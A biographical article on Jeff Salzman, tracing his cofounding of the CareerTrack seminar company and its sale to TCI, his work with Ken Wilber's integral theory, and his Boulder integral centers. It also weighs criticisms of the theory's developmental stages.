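# Jeff Salzman: from CareerTrack to The Daily Evolver

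## Who is Jeff Salzman, and what is integral theory?

Jeff Salzman is a podcaster and teacher in Boulder, Colorado, who comments on politics and culture through integral theory, the writer Ken Wilber's attempt to fit many accounts of mind, culture and society into one framework. Earlier he co-founded CareerTrack, which sold low-priced business seminars. His seminar work and his cultural commentary are probably more closely related than they look. *Jeff Salzman*, a short biography from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank where he is a director, describes his whole career as thirty years in "adult education and transformation". He is also a long-time spiritual practitioner with a master's degree in Indo-Tibetan Buddhism from Naropa University. Wilber writes about how adults develop and extends the idea to whole societies, so people who share his belief that societies grow up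 in stages have a reason to follow the news.

The career in dates:

- 1982 to 1995: CareerTrack, with co-founder Jimmy Calano.
- 2004 to 2007: the Integral Institute, the organization Wilber founded to develop and teach the theory.
- From 2007: Boulder Integral, a center for integral study and practice that Salzman co-founded.
- After that: The Daily Evolver, the podcast he created and hosts.

The dates of Salzman's work with Wilber come from a biography on the website New Republic of the Heart. Sources differ slightly on CareerTrack's founding year. According to CU Boulder's *James (Jimmy) Calano*, Calano ran the company for 13 years and then sold it to a multinational, which fits 1982 to 1995. CU Boulder's *Jimmy Calano* dates the founding to three years after his 1978 graduation, or about 1981.

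Wilber, born in Oklahoma City in 1949, left university without a degree and has written mostly outside academia since. *The Spectrum of Consciousness* (1977) combined Western psychotherapy with Eastern religion, and *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995) introduced the four-part grid described below. Integral Life's *Who is Ken Wilber?* quotes his one major rule, "Everybody is right," which means that everyone holds some piece of the truth and the task is to find where each piece fits. Integral Life, a membership media site that Wilber co-founded in 2007, also likens him to Einstein, but university scholars have been much less enthusiastic.

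The notes to Salzman's *Critic Meets Advocate*, a 2015 podcast conversation with Wilber's critic Frank Visser, call him an "unabashed Wilberian" and a "self-described integral evangelist". His listeners therefore hear Wilber's version of ideas that others interpret differently.

### The four quadrants

Wilber divides any subject along two lines, inner versus outer and individual versus group. The result is four quadrants. Suppose a school bans phones during the day:

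| | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | "I": the student's boredom, relief or anxiety without the phone | "It": what the student does, such as minutes of screen use or test marks |
| Group | "We": what families and teachers take respect and trust to mean | "Its": lockers, timetables, school policy, the law |

Integral writers call the left-hand column interiority. Wilber complains that modern societies trust only the right-hand column, because people can measure what is in it, and so treat feelings and values as slightly unreal. The columns make a useful and fairly harmless checklist. A school board could use it to remember that falling screen time doesn't show whether students feel trusted. The serious disputes are about the stages.

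### Stages, colors and tiers

In integral theory, a stage is a level of personal or cultural development that builds on the ones before it. The colors used to name the stages come from Spiral Dynamics, a model of value systems that Don Beck and Christopher Cowan published in 1996, based on the work of the psychologist Clare Graves. *A brief history of Spiral Dynamics* (Butters, 2015) reports Cowan's story that the colors began as decoration for teaching slides. Wilber later rearranged them to follow the rainbow, so several stages now have two color names.

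The values and dates below follow Integral Life's *The Beams and Struts of Consciousness*, a primer on the stages.

| Stage | Spiral Dynamics | Wilber | What people at this stage care about most | Supposed beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Beige | Crimson (or infrared) | Food, shelter, safety | The start of the human story |
| Tribal | Purple | Magenta | Spirits, magic, belonging | 50,000 years ago |
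| Power | Red | Red | Dominance, immediate reward | 10,000 years ago |
| Traditional | Blue | Amber | Order, sacred tradition, loyalty | 5,000 years ago |
| Modern | Orange | Orange | Freedom, merit, rational progress | 500 years ago |
| Postmodern | Green | Green | Empathy, equality, inclusion | 150 years ago |
| Integral | Yellow | Teal | Fitting the earlier stages together | No date given |
| Later integral | Turquoise | Turquoise | Global wholeness, a living sense of Spirit | No date given |

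The dates are imprecise. Integral Life says the modern stage began 500 years ago with the European Enlightenment, which historians usually place about two centuries later.

In integral theory, nobody skips a stage. Most people have a "center of gravity", the stage they usually operate from, and fall back to earlier stages under stress. Wilber says that later stages "transcend and include" earlier ones. A cell contains molecules but can do things no molecule can. Similarly, a person at the modern stage keeps the capacity for loyalty learned at the traditional stage, but no longer settles every question by loyalty.

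According to Graves, people move to a new stage when life presents problems the old one can't handle. Strongmen fight each other until a group needs shared rules (Blue). When those rules harden into dogma and block new knowledge, people turn to independent reason (Orange). Competition and industry then leave many alienated and the environment damaged, so people begin to value care and inclusion (Green). The psychologist Robert Kegan described the inner side of this change. At first people cannot examine their group's values, because they see everything through them. Later they can ask, "I was raised to believe this, but is it true?"

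The six stages from Beige to Green make up the first tier. According to the theory, people in this tier tend to take their own worldview for the only correct one. The second tier begins with Yellow, where a person can see value in every earlier stage. In Sounds True's *Integral Transformation, Part One*, Wilber places Green in the first tier despite its adherents' emphasis on inclusion, citing Graves and Abraham Maslow, the psychologist known for the hierarchy of needs. Integral theorists complain that people at Green welcome many perspectives but distrust any ranking of them, and so struggle to say that one is better than another.

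For a commentator, this claim is the most attractive in the scheme and the riskiest. It offers a position above a culture war from which to appreciate every side. Salzman has used it widely, in commentaries that range, in Integral Life's *Jeff Salzman*, from school shootings and gender fluidity to Ukraine and Judge Judy.

In *Can Integral Theory Transform Civilization and save Humanity?*, a Neurohacker Collective podcast interview, Wilber distinguishes "growing up" through the stages from "waking up", the spiritual path of meditation toward a sense of oneness with everything. A person can progress far in one and very little in the other. His example is an "enlightened Nazi", someone who has had a real mystical experience but whose moral concern still extends only to their own group.

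### A phone ban from four stages

In the school example, a traditional parent supports the phone ban because children should follow school rules. This parent thinks that texting in class insults the teacher and that the penalty should be the same for everyone. A modern parent wants to know whether bans raise marks, and would try one for a term, compare the results, and drop it if nothing changed. A postmodern parent asks whom the ban hurts, such as a girl who interprets for her parents by phone or a boy who wears headphones to cope with a loud cafeteria, and whether anyone asked the students.

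These parents will irritate each other, because the traditional parent hears the exceptions as excuses and the postmodern parent hears the talk of respect as a demand for obedience. Someone thinking integrally would try to keep what each is protecting, perhaps with a clear rule, a review after one term, and exemptions that students help to write. They would also look for the unhealthy form of each concern, such as punishment for its own sake or consultation that never reaches a decision.

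Stages describe how people reason, though, rather than what they conclude. Integral Life points out that two people can hold the same belief from entirely different stages. All three parents might vote for the ban, and their votes would reveal nothing about their stages. A vote for a political party likewise reveals rather little, which is easy to forget once colors become nicknames for political camps. A sensible principal who had never heard of Wilber could also arrive at the same compromise, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't support it.

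Salzman also applies the stages to himself, recounting his own passage through them in the 2020 episode *My Spiral Unfolding So Far*. The notes to *Jeff Salzman (Part 1)*, a Deep Transformation interview recorded in September 2021, list "modern Jeff vs. traditional Jeff vs. postmodern Jeff" and, a few minutes later, "MAGAstan vs. Woke-astan". The same stages are used to describe both his life and a divided country, and the main question about them is whether they can do both.

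### How well does the theory stand up?

The part about individuals has precedents in established psychology. Jean Piaget studied how children's reasoning changes, Lawrence Kohlberg did the same for moral judgment, and Jane Loevinger and Kegan extended stage research to adults. Psychologists still argue about how sharply the stages are divided, but the idea of an ordered sequence is common in the field. Wilber told Neurohacker Collective that researchers had tested some of these models in more than 40 cultures.

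That doesn't establish the combined ladder. Integral Life argues that researchers working independently converged on "a remarkably similar map", but acknowledges in the same primer that Kegan has a single stage where Wilber has both Orange and Green. This disagreement matters because any integral reading of the culture wars depends on the line between modern (Orange) and postmodern (Green). Graves's own evidence is also thinner than his admirers suggest. Steve McIntosh, who belongs to Salzman's circle as president of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, credits Graves in *Integral Consciousness* with revealing "distinct, cross-cultural stages". Butters describes more than thirty years of close observation, but adds that Graves used his own students as subjects without telling them, watching through two-way mirrors and secretly recording them. Apart from the ethical problems, students are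 a poor sample for cross-cultural claims.

Butters recounts that Graves's successors extended his work from individuals to societies. But evidence that children move from concrete to abstract reasoning does not show that civilizations do. One consequence of the extension is that most of humanity would fall below the level at which universal rights become obvious, since Integral Life cites an estimate that only 25 to 40 percent of the world's adults have stable access to the abstract reasoning that the modern stage requires.

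In *Participation, metaphysics, and enlightenment*, the psychologist Jorge Ferrer (2015) attacks the ranking, especially Wilber's spiritual ladder. The ladder puts "nondual" experience, the sense that the self and the divine are one, at the top, religions centered on a personal God lower, and shamanic traditions lower still. Ferrer observes that religious thinkers have long put their own favorite at the top and their rivals below. He also rejects ranking people overall or by any single measure of development, because each person is ahead of others in some respects and behind in others.

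Wilber had already answered Ferrer's earlier work in 2002, dismissing it as "a green-meme approach to spirituality", meaning that Ferrer objects to hierarchy because he is at Green. This is a bad reply, because if every objection to the hierarchy shows only that the objector is at a lower stage, no objection could ever count. Natasha Todorovic, Cowan's business partner, complained that same year that the label discredits a speaker before the argument has begun. Ferrer answered that he does rank spiritual practices, by whether they make people less self-centered and more whole, and whether they favor justice and ecological balance. He admits that his critique is not a definitive refutation, since both frameworks could probably be stretched to fit the same evidence.

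A better defense is Wilber's claim that people develop unevenly, along separate lines such as the cognitive, the emotional and the moral, so a high stage in one is weak evidence of a high stage in the others. This answers much of Ferrer's objection to ranking people as wholes. But referring to a person's center of gravity, or to a "Green" culture, reintroduces an overall ranking.

Others make the charge in political terms. Butters asks whether linking the "primitive" Beige stage with the savannah reflects a colonial attitude, and he relays the researcher Michel Bauwens's description of the Spiral Dynamics user as someone who moves through the world "as a superior being". Bauwens also reported meeting people influenced by the model who said the poor had a right to experience hunger because it matched their level. Cowan replied that the spiral is not a hierarchy of wisdom, decency or worth.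 Beck added that integrating the other stages is a task for the Yellow value system, not for a class of "Yellow" people. Those replies answer the charge of contempt better than the charge of ranking. Butters defends Beck and Wilber against the suspicion of conservative sympathies by noting that Spiral Dynamics assigns conservative ideology to Blue and liberalism to a higher stage, which might not reassure conservatives.

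Part of the dispute is about whether Wilber's critics have understood him. John Abramson (2014), in *Ken Wilber Misunderstood*, argued that Ferrer and Glenn Hartelius had misread key parts of Wilber's work. Hartelius (2015), in *A Startling New Role for Wilber's Integral Model*, replied that Wilber's critics are "unfailingly charged with misunderstanding his views". People inside the movement have also raised concerns. *Provisos from a Users Guide to Integral Developmental Theories* discusses the integral scholar Zachary Stein's warning against confusing facts with values by assuming that a way of thinking is better because it develops later. An essay on Visser's site, Integral World, complains of confusion and "hubris" in the way integralists assign people to stages.

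Wilber holds that Spirit, a kind of intelligence in the universe, drives evolution. Visser thinks this mixes religion into science, a more basic objection than the one about ranking, and he raised it with Salzman in their 2015 conversation. Asked whether integralists were integrating the two or merely mixing them, Salzman said it was probably both, and that this is how people move forward.

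## How did CareerTrack grow, and why was it sold?

Before he took up Wilber's ideas, Salzman made his living from practical advice on subjects such as time management and writing at work. He and Jimmy Calano started CareerTrack in Boulder in 1982 with $10,000, when both were in their mid-20s. Salzman had some experience in advertising and a degree in political science and journalism from Indiana University of Pennsylvania, where he edited the college paper. Calano had a marketing degree and experience in training.

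The fullest account of the company is *TCI's vision for CareerTrack never happened* (1999), which the business newspaper BizWest published the month CareerTrack closed in Boulder. Both founders gave interviews for the article, and the revenue figures probably came from them. The later losses come from court documents.

### How a $50 seminar made money

Short business seminars existed before Salzman and Calano started CareerTrack. Pryor Learning, which became one of their main competitors, credits its own founder, Fred Pryor, with pioneering the one-day version in 1970. CareerTrack's big change was to charge $50 for a seminar when others charged $145.

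A $50 seminar can earn as much as a $145 one, but it needs about three times the audience. Suppose a trainer, a room and travel cost $3,000 for the day. At $145 a head, 21 people cover the cost, but at $50 it takes 60. Each person after that adds nearly $50 in profit, because the only extra expense is some coffee.

CareerTrack looked for that audience by mail. The company compiled names and sent out millions of catalogs and brochures, and a call center took calls from interested people. Direct mail is risky because profit depends on how many people respond, so a partner from advertising was valuable. Suppose a brochure costs 20 cents to print and post. If one recipient in 100 signs up, each $50 seat costs $20 to sell. If only one in 400 does, each seat costs $80 to sell, and the company loses money even before paying for the trainer's travel.

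The trainers then traveled, giving 15 to 20 seminars a quarter in big cities. Their subjects included communication, customer service, management, self-esteem and desktop publishing, and a curriculum department regularly developed new ones. Customers sat in classrooms with desks and tables and got coffee and snacks in the breaks. To save money, a later management moved the seminars into theaters and stopped serving coffee. Complaints rose, according to Bart Emery, who worked at CareerTrack for ten years, because people wanted somewhere to take notes.

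CareerTrack sold the same teaching in two other ways. Its trainers taught seminars at businesses, so one sale could fill a room. The company also recorded seminars on audio and video tape and sold them in shops and by mail order. This didn't require booking a room or flying in a trainer, and people who threw away the seminar brochure might still buy a tape.

Tapes may have been a large part of the business. w3w3's *IQ Awards 2002 Honoring American Innovation* (2002), a notice for a luncheon talk by Calano, lists videotapes and audiotapes ahead of seminars among CareerTrack's products. The notice also credits the company with "market leadership". A CU Boulder profile uses the same phrase and has several nearly identical lines, so both descriptions probably come from Calano's own biography. They are weak evidence of how CareerTrack ranked against its rivals.

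### From $220,000 to nearly $80 million

CareerTrack's revenue grew very fast at first, then much more slowly. The growth rates below are calculated from BizWest's rounded figures, counting 1982 as the first year.

| Period | Revenue at start | Revenue at end | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 1987 | $220,000 | $38 million | About 180% |
| 1987 to June 1995 | $38 million | Close to $80 million | About 10% |

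Revenue grew about 173-fold over the five years of the first period, nearly tripling each year on average. In the second period it roughly doubled over eight years. The CU Boulder profile implies a founding date of 1981, which would extend the second period to nine years and lower its annual growth rate only slightly, to just under 9 percent.

CareerTrack's early percentage growth looks high because it started with only $220,000 in revenue, or 4,400 seats at $50 each. Its annual revenue grew by about $38 million in the first five years and about $42 million in the next eight, when it also expanded abroad, with employees in England and Ireland. Growth was slower in those eight years, but revenue still rose by roughly $5 million a year.

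Salzman's biographies report 3,000 seminars a year and a staff of 300. The number of seminars is plausible, since 40 to 50 cities with 15 to 20 seminars a quarter would be enough. But at $50 a seat, $80 million would require 1.6 million seats, or more than 500 people per seminar, which is too many for a classroom with desks. Unless the figures come from very different years, much of the money must have come from tapes, on-site work or higher prices.

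The founders paid for all this growth themselves. Calano described the method as "No public money; no big debt; nothing; just reinvested profit." Without outside investors, CareerTrack had to absorb its own losses, including $1.5 million in one quarter. That would have been about 7.5 percent of a quarter's sales at 1995 revenue, and a larger share in any earlier year. Calano called the loss "a wake-up call" and attributed the recovery to entrepreneurial skill and good staff. Salzman recalled good marketing, an organization that delivered, and "a certain magic", though the price and the mailing list are a more concrete explanation.

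### The two books

Salzman and Calano also put their advice into two books. The first, *Real World 101* (Calano and Salzman, 1983), was for people leaving college and covered career goals, resumes, interviews, speaking and writing, time management, and investment planning. New View Press in Boulder published it about a year after the company began. Open Library (*Real World 101*, 1983) lists an audio-cassette edition from the same year, so the pair were selling their advice in more than one format almost from the start.

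The original subtitle included the phrases "what college never taught you about career success" and "make it big". Warner Books in New York then took the book on, and "make it big" had become "get ahead" by Calano and Salzman's *Real world 101* (1984). Calano and Salzman's *Real world 101* (1986) was a pocket-size paperback with 231 pages and a short bibliography. Librarians filed it under job hunting, success in business and the employment of college graduates.

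The book was about image as well as technique. According to the bookseller ThriftBooks' description, *Real World 101* teaches readers to "look, think and act like a young achiever" and to negotiate the highest starting salary a company will pay. A customer who reviewed it there about a decade after publication had been assigned it in a college business class. The reviewer liked the step-by-step advice and found even the explanations of credit cards and real estate leverage (buying property with borrowed money) easy to follow.

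Calano and Salzman's second book, *Careertracking* (1988), offered 26 "shortcuts to success" for people who already had a job. The publisher's description called them the creators of the "immensely successful CareerTrack seminar program". Simon & Schuster published the book in the United States. Wildwood House published a British paperback in October of the same year, according to Blackwell's *CareerTracking 26 the Success Shortcuts to the Top* (1988), around the time CareerTrack was expanding overseas.

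The book *Careertracking* was closely tied to the company's tapes. A reader quoted on its ThriftBooks page had first come across the pair by renting their tape series "25 Success Shortcuts", and found that the book was essentially the tapes in print, with at least some passages repeated word for word. The reader counted "probably close to a thousand actionable suggestions", including advice on appreciating art and some already outdated advice on dictaphones, and reported using the suggestions as an intern, a manager and a division chief, and while unemployed.

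The second reader's account of the tapes shows how the business reused its material. Salzman and Calano could record a set of ideas, sell the tapes, print much the same words as a book, and use the book to advertise the seminars. Both readers were enthusiastic customers, so their comments don't show how well the books sold or whether the advice worked for most people.

### The sale to TCI

The buyer was Tele-Communications Inc. (TCI), then the largest cable-television company in the United States. Calano wasn't interested at first because he thought the offer was too low and doubted that the buyers knew the business as well as he and Salzman did. The founders sold in June 1995 because they believed they had taken CareerTrack as far as they could, and because TCI had a lot of money. Salzman was also burned out, and thought he had found "the perfect hand-off".

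The slower growth fits their judgment, though many owners would be happy with 10 percent a year. The way they financed the company is probably a better argument for selling. Reinvested profit had paid for more brochures and more cities, but it would have been a risky way to pay for the television channel TCI's side had in mind.

TCI paid $41 million for CareerTrack's assets, about half of one year's revenue. Whether that was a good price depends on CareerTrack's profit, since seminar companies spend much of their revenue on postage, rooms and trainers. The sale left both founders financially secure. They also signed non-compete agreements, which expired in June 1999.

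Jeffrey Reiss, who had approached Calano together with TCI, became chief executive. TVWeek's *Cowboys on cable's digital frontier* (2001) credits him with helping to found the channels Showtime and Lifetime and the pay-per-view service Request TV. He planned to turn CareerTrack from a direct-mail company into an electronic one, with training on the Internet, interactive CD-ROMs and a professional-development channel called XL.

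The plan was appealing because CareerTrack spent its money on finding people and getting a trainer into a room with them, and a cable company was already connected to their homes. But home viewers wouldn't be buying $50 seats, so CareerTrack would have needed a new way to charge as well as a new way to teach. The plan also depended on TCI launching the channel.

TCI never did. Reiss had spent most of his first year working out what kind of company CareerTrack was, with help from two consulting firms, and staff went through what they called a "vision quest" to describe its direction. The new management also wanted to add a spiritual element to the courses, which employees resented. Emery recalled that after a year and a half, "we basically were doing business the same way ..." Reiss stepped down in August 1996, after 14 months, and later said he had realized TCI wasn't interested in a channel.

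TCI then moved CareerTrack, which had lived on its own profits and sold to working adults, into ETC, a subsidiary that sold mainly to schools. *TCI Launches Company To Provide TV Programs, Software to Schools for Fee* (West, 1996) reported that TCI had announced ETC that February as a service delivering television programs, software and professional-development courses to schools by cable or satellite. The most comprehensive version cost school districts about $265 per student per year. TCI's chief executive, John Malone, regarded ETC as a loss leader and did not expect it to make a profit "for years to come".

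By the end of 1996 CareerTrack had lost $9.9 million, according to the court documents, and its revenue dropped by another $3.6 million between January and May 1997. Emery blamed millions of dollars of the losses on an order-taking computer system that the company built but could not get to work. Managers then laid people off, cut the budget for trainers, reduced the curriculum department and replaced call-center staff with temporary workers who knew little about the courses. Thayer Capital, an investment firm in Washington, outbid Knowledge Universe, a training company in Los Angeles, for CareerTrack. Thayer had also acquired a majority of Pryor, and decided to close CareerTrack's Boulder operation, effective April 30, 1999, and combine the two companies in Shawnee Mission, Kansas. Chief Marketer's *CareerTrack’s Closing Has DMers Job Hunting* reported that 30 to 40 direct-marketing staff,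 most of them in creative and marketing jobs, were looking for work.

It is unclear whether CareerTrack would have thrived if its founders had kept it. Calano thought that other training companies had been doing very well. ETC's chief executive, Elliot Gerson, also denied that the industry was unprofitable, and said that TCI had changed its strategy and no longer had anyone interested in education and training. Both men had reasons not to blame the industry, since Calano had built the business and Gerson was explaining why his company had sold it. Emery believed CareerTrack could have recovered, but conceded that its customers might have found other ways to train their employees. Still, CareerTrack had grown for 13 years before it lost nearly $10 million within about 18 months of changing hands, and a sudden collapse in demand would have hurt its competitors too.

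Pryor Learning, which counts CareerTrack among its acquisitions, still sells live seminars alongside online ones. An undated brochure on its website, *Leadership & Management Skills for Women*, advertises a single day of training under the CareerTrack name and lists a phone number and mailing address for enrollment. The brochure claims that it is possible to become a better leader in one day.

Calano divided his time between Boulder and Vail and took up private investing and nonprofit work. He later led the Boulder Investment Group, and CU Boulder credits him with helping it grow from a dozen members to 1,000. By the spring of 1999, Salzman was giving talks on meditation in Boulder and Santa Fe and was about to help build an orphanage in Honduras. Salzman had welcomed the sale with great enthusiasm, but both men told BizWest they were sorry it had turned out badly for CareerTrack's staff.

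## What did Salzman do at the Integral Institute and Boulder Integral?

Salzman was about 40 and burned out when TCI bought CareerTrack. He told BizWest he had wanted to do something else with his life. Much of what he did next was Buddhist. Besides giving his talks on meditation, he has led many retreats, according to his biography at Deep Transformation. His biographies give no date for his master's degree from Naropa, a Buddhist-inspired university in Boulder, so it's unclear whether he earned it before or after he began giving the talks.

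It is also unclear how he came across Wilber's work, since neither his biographies nor the published notes to interviews about his life explain it. The notes to the Deep Transformation interview and to The New Man Podcast's *Integral Theory and The Cultural Dumpster Fire* both mention *Up from Eden*, Wilber's 1981 history of human consciousness. In the New Man episode, Salzman also discussed Ayn Rand and how he grew up Christian and became a progressive. *Up from Eden* would be a natural favorite for someone who went on to interpret the news as cultural evolution, but it may not have been the first Wilber book he read.

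By 2004 he was working for Wilber, whom Salzman's biography on Integral World calls his "hero".

### Seminars at the Integral Institute

Salzman was the Integral Institute's Director of Training, a member of its Executive Committee and "a major benefactor", according to Bellamy (2007), in *Integral Leadership Steve Frazee on The Gulf Between Theory and Practice*. Bellamy doesn't say how much money he gave. The training job suited Salzman, who had spent 13 years selling seminars at CareerTrack. But while CareerTrack needed huge numbers of people who wanted one useful day, the Institute brought 40 or 50 people to Colorado, sometimes for a week, to study and meditate with Wilber and his colleagues.

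Many participants were professionals. Integral Leadership Review's *The Integral ORGANIZATIONAL Leadership Workshop* (2004) describes a gathering of fifty people, including a New York chief executive, a Microsoft manager, a McKinsey consultant from Germany and a senior official of the Environmental Protection Agency. They meditated every day and did some yoga, qigong or hiking. In one exercise they spoke as leaders at different stages. The trainers also taught Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey's method for finding the competing commitments that keep people from changing.

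Diane Hamilton, a student of the Zen teacher Genpo Roshi, led a session of his Big Mind technique, in which people speak as different parts of themselves and then as a boundless awareness that contains them all. In *Big Presence Excerpts from an Interview with Diane Hamilton* (Volckmann, 2005), the interviewer told Hamilton that nearly everyone had rated the session the most powerful experience of the week.

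Meditation was also central to another of the Institute's leadership workshops. *The Integral Leadership Workshop*, in Integral Leadership Review, reports that Wilber repeatedly described it there as the only demonstrated way to heighten consciousness. This was a strong claim for a leadership workshop, but it fits Salzman's own path from business to Buddhism.

The Institute also taught people outside business. In *An Integral trip to DENVER to meet KEN WILBER*, a scholarship student describes joining 40 people from various countries and professions for a course on personal practice in March 2005. Bellamy (2005) reported in *Integral for the Masses i-WET* that the Institute took a shorter weekend training to San Francisco and New York that summer.

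Participants at the 2004 leadership workshop were mostly enthusiastic. The Microsoft manager said she had accepted that her center of gravity was now Yellow, and found this joyful and empowering. The McKinsey consultant, Oliver Triebel, was less satisfied. He thought some of the material was "fairly light, not precise", and wanted to know what you get if you average a green, an orange and a blue person. The reviewer for Integral Leadership Review complained that the trainers used the colors to stereotype behavior, and expected a critic to dismiss his complaint as Green. The reviewer interviewed participants during the workshop, so their comments can't show whether it made them better leaders.

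### A practice in a box

The Institute also sold its methods for use at home. Salzman was one of the five authors of the guide to its boxed set, along with Wilber and the teacher Terry Patten. As Morelli, Leonard and colleagues (2005), in *Your Guide to the ILP Starter Kit*, explained, Integral Life Practice means choosing at least one exercise from each of four "modules":

- **Body:** weightlifting, yoga, a diet, or a ten-minute routine called the 3-Body Workout.
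- **Mind:** reading and study, especially of integral theory.
- **Spirit:** meditation or prayer.
- **Shadow:** work on the parts of oneself that one disowns. In the 3-2-1 Process, a person describes someone or something that disturbs them, talks to it, and then speaks as if they were it.

People could add practices for ethics, sex, work, emotions and relationships. Those in a hurry could finish everything in about ten minutes a day by using "1-Minute Modules", such as a single set of 8 to 12 repetitions that exhausts one muscle group. The box contained five DVDs, two CDs, a handbook and a poster.

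Like CareerTrack's tapes and the book *Careertracking*, the kit offers short, practical steps for busy people. It has five authors, though, so it's hard to know how much of that approach came from Salzman. The guide says readers will be "shocked at the improvement in just one month" from the strength exercise. It describes a "causal body" of vast spaciousness with the same confidence. The benefits of exercise are well established, but the evidence for the causal body is what meditators report experiencing.

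### The Steve Frazee episode

Most of this story comes from Steve Frazee, who told it to Bellamy a few months after leaving the Institute. Frazee had helped found a company that processed credit, debit and gift cards, and was about to sell it when he attended his first Institute workshop in March 2005. The Institute invited participants to help finance its work. Frazee asked to see the business plan and the accounts first, and the response was a stunned silence. He was told that nobody had asked before, and one senior official explained that most people gave "because Ken is Ken".

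Frazee offered to work unpaid instead, starting that July, and to donate money monthly. He found an organization that was spending cash quickly, lacked basic processes and relied largely on young, idealistic volunteers. He wanted to be its strategist or, as he liked to put it, Wilber's plumber. In the late summer of 2006, with Wilber seriously ill, Salzman announced to a meeting of donors that Frazee would be the Institute's first chief executive. Frazee hadn't applied or interviewed for the job, and nobody had discussed it with him.

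He took it anyway. He raised pledges, set salaries and introduced medical and dental insurance. He also argued with Wilber, who believed an integral organization must be full of integral people. Frazee wanted a controller who always followed every rule, and said he had no use for "post-modern accounting". Colleagues called him Orange because he talked about business, and he complained that people around the Institute used the colors to denigrate each other's work. In late November 2006 he decided his differences with Wilber were irreconcilable, and left. He admitted making mistakes and wished he had built more trust.

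Bellamy sympathizes with Frazee and quotes no reply from Wilber or Salzman, though he mentions that some people denied Frazee had ever been the real chief executive or described the appointment as temporary. The closest account of the Institute's side comes from Robb Smith, the former venture capitalist who took over as chief executive. In April 2007 Smith told a group in Seattle that the Institute couldn't be second tier until it had some basic first-tier structures, according to Integral Leadership Review's *Talk About Altitude! From the Mile High City to the Emerald City* (2007). He also conceded that the Institute had sometimes mistaken the unconventional for something more advanced than convention, for example in its massive web portal.

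Smith's talk supports Frazee's main complaint about management, but it doesn't settle how Frazee got the job or how colleagues treated him. His complaint about colors is believable, though, because the 2004 workshop reviewer had seen similar stereotyping, and one reader commented on Bellamy's article that Frazee "sounded only at the 'orange' vMeme to me!" ("vMeme" is the Spiral Dynamics term for a value system).

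Another reader, Robin Reinach, defended Wilber's position with an example she attributed to him. If Green players replace the Red players in a poker game, the game becomes Green without passing through the stages in between. On this view, a group is only as developed as its members, so a second-tier organization needs second-tier people. Frazee replied that this works for poker, but if the players decide to build a university, they will need people who know how to run one. Frazee has the better argument. Wilber's own idea of separate lines of development supports it, since someone at a high stage in one line may be unable to manage a payroll.

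Salzman's part in this is puzzling. He had helped build a company that funded itself from its profits, so he must have known the purpose of a business plan. Perhaps that is why he wanted an entrepreneur in charge. But he also sat on the Executive Committee of an organization that, according to Frazee, had no plan to show a donor. Announcing a chief executive before asking him to take the job was also a poor start.

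The Institute's reputation within the movement suffered in other ways. Beams and Struts' *Ken, II, MI and the State of My Integral Enterprise* associated it with "turf wars, power politics and empire building", but acknowledged that the same patterns existed elsewhere among integralists.

### Boulder Integral, 2007 to 2011

Salzman's next project was Boulder Integral, which he opened in an old church in September 2007 with Nomali Perera, Ross Hostetter and Jason Lange. Perera had been an early member of the Institute's staff, according to Integral European Conference's *Integral! Let’s Not Vanish Into Thin Air*.

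In a statement reproduced in *Profile* (2008), the founders described Boulder Integral as one of the first "walk-up, embodied integral communities in the world" and looked forward to an "Integral Age". They admitted that they were still working out what living in an "explicitly integral" way meant. One weekend in September 2008, the 7,000-square-foot building hosted a Ken Wilber study group, an event called "A Deeper Life", and a launch party for the book *Integral Life Practice*.

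Boulder Integral charged for some events and gave members a discount. An afternoon on health and healing with Wilber and the psychiatrist Roger Walsh in June 2011 cost $95, or $85 for members. Salzman recorded a conversation with Walsh beforehand, which *Jeff Salzman and Dr. Roger Walsh* (2011) recommended as a free preview.

Salzman's own main program was the Integral Incubator, a five-day residential course for people who wanted to make progress on what his biography calls "the calling of their lives". *Integral Incubator Day 1 Without Words* (2010), a participant's diary, describes the first day. In the morning the group met the coaches, and the diarist dived under other people's legs to reach the signup board and get a session with Salzman. The diarist said the afternoon felt like "the most focused study hall you ever sat in". In the evening everyone gave an unplanned performance, and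 the diarist acted out the essence of a book in 60 seconds without words.

Some participants were writing integral novels. Others were interested in socially responsible investing or wanted to expand a coaching practice, and a couple had come to figure out what their project was. The diary is a good record of why people enjoyed the Incubator, but it covers only the first day, so it can't show how many of the projects succeeded.

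### The Integral Center and the closure

After four years, the founders handed Boulder Integral over to Robert MacNaughton and his team, who renamed it The Integral Center. That would put the change in 2011, but Emerge's *Robert MacNaughton* dates the new center's founding to 2013. Perhaps the new team took time to set it up. Salzman stayed involved as a member of the Integral Center's "founding circle" and was still teaching there around 2015.

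In *The First Church of Integral*, the notes to his farewell conversation with MacNaughton, Salzman wrote that the two men had different approaches but the same two goals. They wanted to provide a building where integral teachers and students from all over the world could meet, and to help local enthusiasts become a community, though Salzman was vague about what kind. He claimed "significant success" with the first goal and "many wild and wooly attempts" at the second, apparently meaning that the community never quite took root.

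There is some independent evidence for the success. The center attracted well-known integral teachers, and a 2013 gathering there drew people from eight countries besides the United States. The center had trouble with the second goal, perhaps because members of a local community have to get along for years, not just enjoy a weekend visit.

MacNaughton was more critical in his interview with Emerge. He talked about the shadow side of idealism, leadership and patriarchy, and his concerns about the worldwide spread of authentic relating, a set of exercises in which people tell each other frankly what they notice and feel. The Integral Center had taught one such practice, Circling. He also discussed "intersubjective reductionism", which seems to mean treating everything as a matter of relationships. In Wilber's terms, that would be living in the "We" quadrant and neglecting the other three.

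Sources also differ about when the center closed. Emerge reports that it closed at the end of 2018, but the title Salzman gave the farewell dates it from 2007 to 2019. The building may have closed some months before the two men said goodbye to it. It is not clear why the center closed. A regional flood badly damaged the lower floor in 2013, and the center asked for donations to repair it, but that was five years earlier.

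### The Integral Living Room

By then Salzman had found another way to bring integralists together, working with Patten and Hamilton, his colleagues from the Institute. The three had already led the Institute's seminars together, then a series of spiritual gatherings from 2009 to 2012 and a New Year conference. From October 31 to November 3, 2013, they hosted about 100 people in the former church for the first Integral Living Room. Aurami (2014), a participant, described the event in *The Integral Living Room*, a long and mostly admiring report.

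The hosts wanted conversation to be the main event. They wanted to explore "we-space", the sense of shared awareness that can develop in a group, and let it shape the program. There were no slides and few lectures. Participants began on Halloween by putting on masks and speaking as their secret alter egos. They did exercises in small groups, chose topics for their own discussions, and revised the schedule as they went. When the energy dropped, Salzman led them in "Row, Row, Row Your Boat", which he called the most spiritual song ever.

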